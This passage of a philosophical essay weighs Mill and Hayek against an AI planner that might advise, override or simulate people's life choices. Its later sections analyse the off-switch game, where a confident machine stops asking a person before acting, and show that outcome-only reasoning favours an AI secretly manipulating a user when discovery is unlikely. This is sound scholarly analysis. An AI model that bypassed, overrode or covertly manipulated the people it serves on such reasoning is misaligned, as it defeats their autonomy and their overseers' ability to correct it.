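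The episode has limits as a refutation. Mill says he never doubted that happiness is the end of life, but he gave up the belief that people can reach it by aiming at it directly. He also says the crisis began in a dull state of nerves that anybody might fall into, and *Poetry, Pushpin and the Non-Instrumental Valuing of Nature* mentions the suspicion that an underlying condition came first and the philosophical explanation later. We have only Mill's life and nothing to compare it with, so we can't tell how much of the collapse was due to Bentham. Mill himself was quick to generalise, and felt that the flaw in his life "must be a flaw in life itself".

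More people would help, and some experiments in living require them, since one person cannot test a new way for a community to raise its children. Muldoon (2015), in *Expanding the Justificatory Framework of Mill's Experiments in Living*, develops a collective version of Mill's idea, in which a political culture is justified because people can reject its consensus and try alternatives. In passages quoted by Schliesser, Muldoon adds that such experiments go on continuously and can test ideas about what people owe one another as well as about a good life.

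### Hayek on aims nobody has yet

Mill's experimenters test ways of living well. In the extract FEE reprinted, Hayek adds that people's aims can also change. A new aim can begin with a few individuals and later become almost everyone's, and we do not know what another generation will find good or beautiful. A planner that satisfied every present want would therefore be relying on information that goes out of date. Hayek trusted the competing efforts of many people to bring about "what we shall want when we see it".

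He imagined a society that allowed only actions supported by the best available knowledge. People there might learn to predict the results of everything they did and never be disappointed. Their civilisation would then come to a standstill, because nothing would happen that they could learn from. Forecasts in such a society would improve because people did fewer surprising things, as happened on a small scale when the careers service raised its score by making the woman's clicks more predictable.

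Hayek thought organisations could try things as well as individuals could, but he objected to any body with the power to stop others from trying. He said that when a society grants such power on the presumption that someone has superior knowledge, the process stops being experimental. The AI in the erosion argument fits this description closely.

Hayek's account of how these experiments get judged is less convincing. He says that the decline of the groups that held "wrong" beliefs will ultimately decide what is good or bad. But a group can flourish by making its members miserable. Hayek himself warns against inferring what our values ought to be from the fact that they evolved. An outcome-only rule would rank outcomes by how well people's lives go, not by which groups last. The claim that aims are open does not depend on this part of his theory.

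Of these premises, superior knowledge bears most directly on human fallibility and on Hayek's claim that the gap between what the wisest and the most ignorant person know is tiny compared with all the knowledge a civilisation uses. That claim compares only humans, and an AI's knowledge need not fall within the human range. Superior knowledge bears less on open aims, because records of what people want now cannot include wants that nobody has formed yet, although an AI might predict how new wants will arise. Hayek's point that free action makes complete foresight impossible does not rest on limited intelligence. The hardest premise to assess is Mill's, that the worth of a way of life has to be proved in practice, though the trial would be unnecessary if an AI could work out the result beforehand.

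### What a trial is worth

Suppose that a town has 1,000 people and that its usual way of life is worth 70 to each of them. There is an untried alternative, which has a 30 per cent chance of being worth 80 and a 70 per cent chance of being worth 50. On average it is worth

0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 50 = 59.

One person who tries it can expect to lose 11. If everyone then learns the result, the other 999 can switch if it is good and ignore it if it is bad, so each has a 30 per cent chance of gaining 10. Together they can expect to gain 999 × 0.3 × 10 = 2,997.

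Better forecasting changes this less than one might think. An AI that knew the answer for certain would make the trial unnecessary, and the town could expect to gain 3,000. The trial brings 2,997 less 11, or 2,986, so perfect foresight is worth only 14 more. If the AI is not certain, let *p* be its estimate of the chance that the new way is worth 80. The trial then costs 20 − 30*p* and brings the others 9,990*p*, so it is worth running if

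*p* > 20/10,020, or about 0.002.

The AI would have to be about 99.8 per cent sure that the new way was worse before it had reason to cancel the trial, and about 99.9998 per cent sure in a country of a million people. These figures make it easier to believe Hayek's remark that a freedom used by one person in a million may matter more than any that everyone uses.

The example assumes that one person's trial shows everyone else what the new way of living would be worth to them. People differ, but the trial is still worthwhile if its result holds for only four others, who together can expect to gain 12. The example also assumes that they hear the true result. Blasi observes that the companies that control the main online channels select content to get clicks, not for accuracy. A dramatic failure might therefore become better known than a quiet success.

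So even a planner with good estimates would want the trial. But it could assign the trial to someone, and the example gives it a reason to. If everyone in the town thinks only of their own life, nobody will give up 70 for an expected 59, and the 2,986 is lost. Disapproval makes volunteering even less attractive. Swan (2007), in *When Experiments in Living Go Awry*, suggests that the people Mill accused of conforming without thinking may have asked themselves whether an unusual life was worth the criticism and the snickers.

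In real towns, the usual way suits some people badly, and they are the most likely to volunteer to try something else. If the usual way is worth only 55 to someone, a trial with an expected value of 59 is an improvement, and the town gets its trial without anyone expecting to be worse off. However, a planner that knew everyone well could also find that person and assign them the trial. The example therefore supports experiment, but we need a further reason before it supports freedom.

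### Ideas a planner would not have

One possible reason is that a planner can assign only the trials it thinks of. In the text that FEE reprinted, Hayek argues that new ideas mostly come from people doing things in new circumstances with the tools they happen to have, and that the supply of ideas would run out if people were free only to think and talk. A woman who works nights and can't find food at two in the morning has more occasion to think of a midnight noodle shop than someone in a planning office does.

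This is a good argument against an office, but an AI might produce more ideas in an hour than the town does in a century. If machines ran the kitchens, it could also be on the spot. It would have difficulty choosing which ideas to try. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* found that the predictions of many present models stay close to what is typical. A planner that used such predictions to choose trials would tend to favour lives that suit typical people, which are the lives we already know most about. That finding concerns prediction and not invention, and later systems may do better at both.

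People are more likely to find a better way of life if they try different ones. Suppose that ten people each try a different new way of life, and that each way has an independent 30 per cent chance of being better than the usual one. The chance that at least one is better is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. If all ten try the same new way, the chance is only 30 per cent. The expected cost is the same in both cases.

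A town could lose this variety even without a planner. If everyone asks the same AI how to live, each person may get a better suggestion than they would have thought of alone, while the town as a whole tries fewer things. Researchers who graded each plan separately would see only the improvement. To find the loss, they would have to compare people's plans with one another and with those of similar people who had not used the AI.

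The argument from missing ideas gives even a well-informed planner a reason to let people propose trials and to listen to their proposals. It doesn't show that the planner must let people act on them, since a planner could collect suggestions from everyone and still decide who tries what. Hayek's best answer is that we don't know who will use freedom well, so we can give it to that person only by giving it to everyone. But an AI that knows more than we do might be able to identify that person.

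### Lives people choose and lives they are given

People may experience a way of life differently if a planner assigns it to them than if they choose it, so an assigned trial could give the wrong answer. Swan reads Mill as holding that choosing a way of life voluntarily can make it the best one for that person.

Robert Owen, a British factory owner who later became a socialist, ran something close to an assigned trial at his mill village of New Lanark in the early nineteenth century. As Schliesser describes it, Owen housed, fed, educated and drilled his workers, and called this an experiment. He wanted to test principles that he thought would work anywhere, and he proposed to apply them to the whole nation from above. The village was very profitable. But Owen also taught the villagers his principles from a very early age, so their approval would be weak evidence that he was right, and he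 did not share his data. Later in life he turned to smaller communities organised from below, such as New Harmony.

Mill's education was also an assigned trial, and it still produced evidence. He was taught from childhood to think as his father and Bentham did, so his unhappiness is much stronger evidence against their theory than his happiness would have been for it. Training people to approve of a way of life therefore weakens the evidence when the trial seems to succeed, but may strengthen it when the trial fails.

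But Mill's father, who most needed to know about the failure, may not have heard of it. Mill says his father was the last person he would have turned to for help, and that he saw no use in paining him with the news that his plans had failed. People have reasons to hide their unhappiness from whoever arranged their lives. An AI that could detect it anyway would not need to be told.

Assigning people to ways of life also has some merit. Medical researchers assign treatments at random because people who volunteer for a treatment may differ from those who don't. If only people who hate office work open noodle shops, their contentment is weak evidence of how much other people would like running one. A planner that wants to know what a way of life is like for people placed in it should run an assigned trial, though a trial that people choose is better for learning what it is like for those who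 choose it.

The value of a way of life can depend on whether a person chose it. Suppose a new way of life is worth 80 to people who choose it and 60 to people who are assigned to it, while the usual one is worth 70. A planner that assigns someone to the new way sees a result of 60 and drops the idea, so people who would have chosen it lose 10 each. The planner makes this mistake even with perfect measurements, because it measured an assigned life instead of a chosen one. If it measures a chosen life, it learns that the new way is worth 80 only to those who choose it, and it then does best by letting people choose.

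That is the strongest outcome-based argument for freedom the example provides, and an AI's greater knowledge does not weaken it. Its scope depends on how often choosing makes that much difference. Choosing probably matters a lot for a religion, a marriage or a vocation, and hardly at all for a brand of flour. An AI might also get around the argument by persuading people that they had chosen a life it had arranged for them, though the measured value would then depend on their not finding out.

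Choice matters in judging the results too. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, discusses how Haiti, Jamaica and the United States experimented with systems of free labour after the abolition of slavery. By contesting the terms of that labour, formerly enslaved people played a critical part in shaping how their societies understood freedom. She argues that moral biases are more likely to be corrected when everyone affected helps to design and interpret the experiment. If families chose to work shorter hours, a planter who judged free labour by the harvest might have considered it a failure, while the families might have seen the shorter hours as the point.

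### Mistakes that everyone shares

When one person chooses a bad way of life, other people can see that it is bad and avoid it, but if a planner chooses it for everybody, they all suffer and may have nothing to compare it with.

Suppose people must choose between two untried ways of life, one worth 80 and the other 50, and nobody knows which is which. Each person picks the better one 70 per cent of the time. A planner picks it 90 per cent of the time and puts everyone into its choice. After one generation, free people can see both ways in practice and all move to the better one, while the planner's society has seen only one. The table gives the expected total per person, summed over the generations.

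| Generations so far | Free choice | One planner | Planner that keeps a few people in the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 77 | 77 |
| 2 | 151 | 154 | 157 |
| 3 | 231 | 231 | 237 |
| 4 | 311 | 308 | 317 |

The planner does better at first because it judges better. Free choice catches up after three generations and then stays ahead, because free people learn from their mistakes and the planner's society does not. But a planner that keeps a few people living the other way, as a comparison, does better than either. (The last column ignores the small loss to those few.) So the fact that everyone shares a planner's mistakes does not by itself justify freedom. If only total welfare matters, one mistake affecting 1,000 people is as bad as 1,000 separate mistakes that each do the same harm to one person, unless the shared mistake is harder to discover or reverse.

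The comparison works only if the planner can recognise the better result. Suppose it measures well-being by how cheerful people seem, and the worse way of life makes people cheerful and shallow. It will then compare both groups and keep everyone in the worse way of life. More data of the same kind will only make it more confident. James Mill could have made this sort of mistake. If he had heard about his son's breakdown, he might have concluded that the training had been too weak, because he thought the aim of education was to make the right associations as strong as possible.

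Catching an error like that requires judges who do not use the planner's measure, such as people who can leave a way of life. If many of the cheerful people leave when they get the chance, the planner has evidence that its measure is missing something. The evidence isn't conclusive, because they may leave for bad reasons, but the planner cannot get it at all if it decides who lives where. An outcome-only rule therefore gives the planner a reason to leave people free to go, for as long as the planner might be wrong about what makes a life good. The strength of that reason depends on how likely the error is, and a planner confident in its measure will tend to think it unlikely.

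### Simulated lives

An AI might avoid this by simulating the untried way of life. Then nobody in the town would have to lose 11, and the AI could test thousands of alternatives before recommending one.

A simulation of people is only as accurate as the theory of people built into it. James Mill believed that habit and association can attach lasting pleasure to almost any object, and he planned his son's education around that theory. A simulation built on it would have predicted that his son would become a happy young reformer. His son learned otherwise because his mind did not behave as the theory predicted. Present systems give similar grounds for caution. Peng and colleagues' digital twins did poorly on new questions, and Centaur drifted away from human behaviour when it ran on its own simulated choices. Simulating an untried way of life raises both problems, because the way of life is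 new and goes on for years.

Better systems may overcome these problems, but to confirm this, researchers would have to compare simulations with real lives, including unusual ones, that the simulations had not learned from. A society that stopped trying new ways of living would gradually run out of such lives. Its simulations might stay accurate about the old ways, but nobody could check their accuracy about new ones.

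Suppose, though, that a simulation did get a new way of life right in every detail, including how people felt after ten years of it. Something in the computer would then have to play the role that those feelings play in people. Philosophers have not settled whether the simulated people would also feel something. Some think that a mind consists in how its parts interact, whatever they are made of, so a complete enough simulation of a person would have feelings. Others think that feeling requires a living body or a particular kind of physical process, so a simulated person would not suffer, just as a simulated storm would not get anyone wet.

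An AI would not always need that much detail. Astronomers can predict an eclipse without reproducing one, and an AI might predict how the woman would feel about running a shop by studying people who already run one. But this depends on somebody having lived a similar life. The less a new way of living resembles anything in the record, the more of the person the AI would have to reproduce to find out what it is like, and the more likely the simulation is to contain somebody. A rough simulation may therefore be harmless but uninformative about the lives that most need testing.

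If simulated people do feel, Mill's premise still holds, because someone has to live the new life before anyone knows what it is worth. But the simulated people would not have chosen that life and could leave it only if the AI let them, so their evidence might have the same faults as evidence from any other assigned trial. A rule that judges only outcomes would have to count their suffering along with everyone else's. If a computer ran a million lives to test one idea for a town of 1,000, and many of those lives were miserable, the misery could easily outweigh anything the town stood to gain.

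## Whether superior knowledge justifies advice or command

Suppose an AI has learned from records, trials or simulations that the woman would be better off keeping her job than opening the noodle shop. It could stop her from signing the lease, or it could just tell her what it has learned.

The earlier numerical example left out advice. In it, the person choosing was right 80 per cent of the time and the AI 95 per cent, and interference counted as a loss of 5 points. But an AI that can override someone can usually talk to them first, so the right comparison is between the AI deciding alone and the person deciding with its advice. If advice makes her right 93 per cent of the time, overriding her gains only 2 points, which is less than the 5 lost by interfering.

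| Who decides | Accuracy | Cost of interference | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooser alone | 80% | 0 | 80 |
| AI, overriding her | 95% | 5 | 90 |
| Chooser with the AI's advice | 93% | 0 | 93 |

On these numbers, the AI's knowledge is a reason to inform her but not to decide for her. Premise 4 of the erosion argument, that nothing else in the results favours free choice, would then be false.

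She does not have to follow the advice every time. Suppose she adopts the AI's answer in a share *a* of cases, whether or not it is right, and otherwise keeps her own. Her accuracy is then 80 + 15*a* per cent. Advice does as well as override when *a* is two thirds, and her accuracy reaches 93 per cent when *a* is about 87 per cent.

But if a good choice were worth more than 250, instead of 100 as in the example, the AI's remaining lead of 2 percentage points would be worth more than 5, and overriding her would again have the higher value unless its cost rose with the stakes. Her accuracy can also vary around the average of 93 per cent. Advice might bring her to 95 per cent in the three quarters of choices she handles well and only 87 in the rest. A rule that counts only outcomes would then let the AI override her in that weaker quarter, where it would be 8 points ahead.

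### When advice fails

Some knowledge is hard to pass on. An AI might have compared thousands of shop owners and still be unable to explain why it expects a particular owner to regret her lease. It can give her its verdict and its track record, and she can rely on them as patients rely on doctors whose reasoning they cannot follow. But she cannot easily correct a verdict without knowing which facts went into it. If the AI doesn't know that her sister has promised her a loan, she may not realise she should mention it.

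People can also believe good advice and fail to act on it. The Cosmos Institute essay *Brave New Nudge* opens with someone who eats sensibly all day but overeats at ten at night, and a calorie label wouldn't help him. Overriding his choice might help, but so might an arrangement he agrees to beforehand, such as telling a delivery app to refuse his orders after nine. Because he consented, this is not paternalism, even if he regrets the arrangement at ten o'clock.

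In Mill's example of the unsafe bridge, there is no time for advice. Automatic braking before a collision is a modern case, and the car's owner can also agree to it in advance. Signing a lease takes weeks, which leaves time for advice.

The last obstacle is distrust. The woman may have a good reason for it, for instance if the AI belongs to the bank that holds her mortgage, and overriding her would then remove her only protection. If she simply dislikes machines, overriding her might improve her results, but her distrust will probably make her resent the interference more, which adds to the harm. An AI that overrides everyone who distrusts it will override people who have good reason to as well as people who don't, and it may be badly placed to tell them apart.

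### People with advice compared with the AI alone

Experiments can test whether advice can raise someone from 80 to 93. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. In over 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The analysis uses Hedges' *g*, the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group.

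People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). The losses came in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing or making images, the estimate was positive (0.19) but could be due to chance. When the person was better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (0.46). The erosion argument concerns cases where the AI is better, and in those the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54).

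An experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, which Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, found both patterns. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone 55 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. The AI also scored 73 per cent when classifying bird pictures, but people alone scored 81 and people with the AI 90. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. Advice closed 14 of the 18 points between people and the AI on the hotel reviews. The remaining 4 points would not make up for a loss of 5, but that figure is invented, and the experiment did not measure a real one.

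Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since analysed 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, and found much the same pattern. People with AI beat people alone (*g* = 0.53), but in the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, they scored 0.35 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, or 0.20 lower with outlying experiments removed. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.35 means that the better solo performer's average score beats about 64 per cent of the combination's scores. The AI's lead over people was again concentrated in decision tasks. Combinations did better when people and AI divided the work between them, but this comparison was exploratory and may reflect other differences between the experiments. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and people checked only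 small samples of that work.

So it would be unsafe to assume that advice will close nearly all of the gap. The experiments do not show that override would be better either, because they do not measure the harm of taking the decision away. They also use tasks whose answers researchers can mark. Someone sorting hotel reviews probably has little private information about them, but the woman knows things about herself that the AI may lack, so advice might work better for choices about one's own life. Wishful thinking is a reason to expect the opposite, since people have more reason to ignore bad news about their own plans than about a hotel.

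The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the studies in the 2024 collection and reports that most of them overlooked features that help participants learn, such as telling them how their decisions turned out. When studies provided both this feedback and explanations from the AI, people working with the AI tended to do better than either alone, while studies with explanations but no feedback tended to find the opposite. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on comparisons between studies. It is also less encouraging for large personal choices, where feedback is scarce. A person sorting reviews can get feedback a hundred times in an afternoon, but the woman will sign very few leases, and if she opens the shop she will never find out how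 the transfer to Lisbon would have gone.

### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

If the AI is right more often than she is, the woman could weigh its verdict against her own reasons, or she could set her reasons aside and believe whatever it tells her. The philosopher Benjamin Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls the second policy AI preemptionism. (He is not the economist Oskar Lange.)

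The main argument for preemptionism is the AI's track record. Suppose there are two options, and the woman and the AI make mistakes independently. They disagree in 23 cases out of 100. The AI is right in 19 of these, and she is right in 4. If she always defers to the AI, she is right 95 per cent of the time. If she insists on her own view in a random half of the disagreements, she is right only 87.5 per cent of the time. Compromise makes her less accurate unless she can tell which disagreements she is right about.

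Lange still rejects preemptionism. Even an excellent authority can miss something that a layperson knows, and people who see an AI succeed repeatedly may assume that it has already considered everything. AI systems can also shape what people read and believe without showing the hesitation or incoherence that sometimes reveals a human expert's failings. And if the AI gives a verdict without reasons, someone who has set aside her own reasons has none left for her belief.

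He proposes treating the AI's verdict as a strong reason that joins the others. The user should normally defer, but should hold back in four circumstances:

- the question is outside the area in which the system has proved reliable
- there are signs of bias or repeated error
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees
- the user has a reason that the AI plausibly did not consider

The example shows how strong a reason of the last kind has to be. When she and the AI disagree, the odds are 19 to 4 that the AI is right, so a warning sign should change her mind only if it is more than 4.75 times as likely to appear when the AI is wrong as when it is right. A vague unease probably fails that test, but the AI's ignorance of her sister's loan might pass. If she could recognise two of the four cases in which she is right, without any false alarms, she would be right 97 per cent of the time,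 more often than the AI.

In ordinary cases, though, Lange's rule and preemptionism lead to the same belief, but his rule has the user stay alert for exceptions, which he thinks will help experts keep their skills. That may be optimistic, because a doctor who looks for an exception several hundred times and finds none is likely to stop looking. Lange also thinks that few current systems meet his conditions for deference, although some narrow medical imaging systems come close.

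His question is about what to believe, and answering it does not settle who should act. The woman may accept the AI's forecast that the shop will pay her 60 per cent of her salary and open it anyway. Even if she would be foolish to ignore the AI's advice, showing that it may compel her takes a further argument.

### Sunstein's choice engines

In *Choice engines and paternalistic AI*, Sunstein (2024) accepts that an AI may know better and tries to leave the decision with the person. He starts from the harm that people do to their future selves through ignorance or bias, which economists call internalities. For example, someone might buy a cheap refrigerator that uses a lot of electricity. A choice engine would estimate what each person would choose with adequate information and without bias, and might then list that option first or select it in advance. Sunstein expects this to save people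 money and time and to improve their health and safety.

In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein imagines that the law might authorise or even require such engines, and argues that they could preserve autonomy and respect dignity while correcting mistakes. But he warns that self-interested firms or badly informed officials might use the engines, and that the engines might deceive or manipulate people, so he calls for legal safeguards. In his 2024 paper, he adds that the engines might have their own biases, including some never seen in humans.

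Sunstein (2024) also leaves some room for command, saying in *Brave New World?* that choice engines might "nudge or require" consumers to take account of costs they impose on other people. Requiring this is override but not paternalism, since its purpose is to protect others, and Mill's principle never covered conduct that harms them. This limit would be hard to maintain in practice, because a shop that stays open until midnight affects the woman's children as well as her. An engine's authority over harm to others could therefore extend to a good deal of her life.

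A preselected option can work where plain advice fails, because it needs no explanation and no willpower. But it works partly because people tend to stick with existing arrangements, which is one of the biases choice engines are supposed to correct. A woman who leaves the box for a pension plan ticked gives much weaker evidence that the plan suits her than if she had agreed to it after hearing the reasons.

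### McCord's objection to good advice

In *Brave New Nudge*, written for the Cosmos Institute, Brendan McCord worries most about choice engines that do exactly what Sunstein hopes. He thinks Sunstein uses Mill's argument about knowledge but leaves out his argument about character. In chapter III of *On Liberty*, Mill says people exercise perception, judgement and even moral preference only when they make a choice, and that these powers, "like the muscular powers, are improved only by being used".

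McCord imagines a woman who accepts an engine's recommendation and gets a better car than she would have picked. She has not weighed the options or asked herself what she wanted, but this hardly matters for one car. If she does the same with every important decision for ten years, she can still reject the engine's advice but no longer has the judgement to know when she should. McCord calls this a ratchet, because the more the engine outperforms her, the more reason she has to defer, and deferring puts her further behind.

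In the numerical example, the ratchet can change which policy an outcome-only rule favours. Suppose the woman still follows the AI in 13 cases out of 15, but her unaided accuracy falls from 80 per cent to 55 through lack of practice. With advice she is still right 89.7 per cent of the time, but override would achieve 90 per cent, so a rule that once favoured advising her now favours overriding her. Override would not restore her judgement, because it would give her even less practice. But if the rule considers only what would be best from now on, how she lost her judgement makes no difference. If the rule were applied at the start and counted the future loss, it might favour having the AI give less help.

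McCord's argument is open to some doubt, because weighing advice also takes judgement, and time saved on choosing a car can go into choosing a career. People also give up many skills without regret. Few drivers, for example, mind that they cannot shoe a horse. He would answer that deciding what matters differs from other skills because people need it to decide which of them they can do without. He adds that people who have deferred for years to an honest engine will be the least able to notice when it starts to serve somebody else, a risk that would count even under an outcome-only rule.

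### Evidence on loss of skill

McCord cites a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues, in which high-school students who practised mathematics with ChatGPT scored 48 per cent higher on the practice problems but 17 per cent lower on later exams taken without it. A version that worked more like a tutor reduced the harm.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked through twelve fraction problems, some with a sidebar AI that already had the solutions. The experimenters then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. Participants who had been given the AI solved 57 per cent of these and skipped 20 per cent, while the others solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

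A flaw in the design may explain part of that gap. The experimenters excluded people who solved too few of the first twelve problems, but weak participants with an AI could pass by copying its answers. A second experiment screened everyone beforehand without AI, and the gap shrank to 71 per cent against 77. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. Liu and colleagues then compared people by how they said they had used the AI.

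| Use of AI in the second experiment | Share of AI group | Solved without AI | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access (control group) | – | 77% | 7% |
| Mainly for answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Had access but did not use it | 12% | 89% | 7% |

All the groups had performed similarly beforehand, but the people who asked the AI for answers did worst. Participants chose how to use the AI, though, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and nobody earned more for a correct answer.

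Other experiments suggest that the way people use AI affects their skills. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked a simulated assistant for help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone. Their later skill was more closely linked to how much reasoning they had done themselves than to how often they had asked for help. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a study by Shen and Tamkin of 52 novice software engineers, in which those with AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, without working significantly faster. An adviser that gives hints may avoid much of this harm, but according to *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), researchers have yet to show that people who get such help become better at working alone than people who had no AI.

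These participants were mostly practising or learning. Whether experts lose skills they already have is a separate question. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues measured how often doctors at four Polish centres found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in examinations done without AI. They compared the three months before the doctors began using AI routinely with the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the rate fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, and with AI they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations.

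The researchers did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives several reasons for doubt. Patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, the researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking, and the detection of advanced growths did not significantly decline. The paper also cites a large body of research on earlier technologies as evidence against general skill loss.

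The evidence supports Mill's claim about practice fairly well for people who are still learning, and more weakly for experts. But the studies only covered fractions, puzzles, code and adenomas. None measured the ability to judge what is worth wanting, which is what McCord's claim is about and would be hard to test because there is no exam for it.

### Where advice becomes control

Mill let people persuade one another as much as they liked, but he was thinking of human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders much stronger than most people meet. Participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who helped choose the topics, did paid research on them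 and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

The debaters moved people 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, and those who talked to an AI gave about 15 pence more than those who talked to professional canvassers.

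The AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters with extra coaching. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

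This last result suggests a way to tell advice from control. Suppose an AI argues for Lisbon and the woman agrees to go. If it could just as easily have talked her into the shop, her agreement is no evidence that Lisbon is better for her, and the choice is the AI's. She decides for herself to the extent that bad advice would not have persuaded her. By this standard, an adviser can take over a decision without threatening her or closing off any option.

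Present systems are still some way from that kind of control. About half of those who initially opposed the policy still did not support it after talking to the AI. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its lead over human persuaders was also smaller among people who knew more about the issue, and most people know more about their own lives than about public policy. But an adviser that people consult every day has more than one conversation in which to persuade them. Limiting it to a few points that they have time to check would make it easier to resist, but would also make good advice easier to ignore.

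Institutions can also turn advice into control. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, imagines an AI that acts in everyone's best interests but becomes something like a guardian of the whole human race, because institutions come to prefer its decisions to people's own. If a bank lent only to businesses the AI had approved, the woman might be unable to pay for her shop, even though nobody had forbidden her to open it. Krook assumes that nothing could make up for the loss of autonomy. A rule that considers only outcomes would deny this, but the bank's policy would restrict her either way.

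The outcome-only reasoning that favoured advice over command has a further difficulty, because it would favour manipulation over both if the AI could manipulate the woman without her noticing. In the example, resentment and enforcement reduced the value of override by 5. Unnoticed manipulation would cause neither, and she would make the AI's choice every time. The result would be worth 95, compared with 93 for honest advice and 90 for override.

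The risk of discovery may change the answer. Suppose that if the woman found out, she would stop listening and fall back from 93 to 80, losing 13 on every later choice. Suppose also that each manipulated choice carries a 1 per cent chance of discovery and she has 20 choices still to make. The expected loss is then 0.01 × 20 × 13 = 2.6, which is more than the 2 that manipulation gains, so honest advice is better. If the chance is half a per cent, the expected loss is only 1.3, and manipulating her is better under the rule.

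## When a better-informed machine stops deferring, and who can check it

An AI that can work out whether manipulating a person would be worthwhile can also work out whether to let her decide at all. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models that choice mathematically. The paper is about when a machine would let a person switch it off, but its model fits any decision that a machine could either make itself or leave to someone else. The model amounts to a formal version of the erosion argument that assumes the machine has good intentions.

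### The off-switch game

The machine in the game can act, do nothing, or propose the action and let a person approve or refuse it. Its only aim is to do what that person wants, but it is not certain what that is.

Suppose an AI handles the woman's correspondence, and her firm offers her the transfer to Lisbon. The AI could accept in her name, let the offer lapse, or put it to her. Accepting is worth 10 if she wants to go and −20 if she doesn't, and an offer that lapses or that she refuses is worth 0. The AI thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that she wants to go, so accepting without asking is worth

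0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.

If the AI asks, she may make a mistake. Suppose she errs 5 per cent of the time, either by refusing a move she would have liked or by agreeing to one she will hate. Asking is then worth

0.8 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.05 × 20 = 7.4.

Asking prevents most of the bad moves, which gains 3.8, and loses a few of the good ones, which costs 0.4.

Now suppose the AI has read ten years of her messages and puts the chance that she would hate Lisbon at 1 per cent. Accepting without asking her is worth 9.7 and asking about 9.4, so the AI does better not to ask. Asking gains only 0.19 because there are hardly any bad moves left to prevent, while her mistakes still take away about 0.5.

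If *q* is the chance that the move is bad for her and *e* is her error rate, asking is better when

20*q*(1 − *e*) > 10(1 − *q*)*e*.

With *e* at 5 per cent, the AI stops asking once *q* falls below about 2.6 per cent. If she never made mistakes, the right-hand side would be zero, and asking would be better as long as there was any doubt. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this for the general case. They also proved that a machine certain of what a person wants does best by deferring only if she is perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a different model, in which a machine dealing with an imperfectly rational person keeps its off switch only if it is uncertain.

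In this model, a well-meaning machine that knew enough would stop deferring to anyone, because nobody is perfectly rational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch. Every adult would be in the toddler's position relative to a machine that knew enough, and Mill's threshold of competence was meant to rule out comparing adults to children in this way.

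Designers could keep a machine unsure on purpose, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that more uncertainty than the evidence warrants reduces the good the machine can do. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same tradeoff: a machine that is too unsure defers so readily that it is of little use.

The game leaves out advice and any harm done by bypassing the woman, both of which matter for liberty. If the AI told her what it knew about Lisbon and this cut her error rate to 1 per cent, asking her would be worth about 9.8, which is better than 9.7. Even an AI with no doubt would gain only 0.5 by not asking, because her mistakes lower the value of asking by only that much. If being bypassed did her more than 0.5 of harm, asking would be better however much the AI knew. That protection is weaker for people who make more mistakes and for choices where more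 is at stake.

### Listening without deferring

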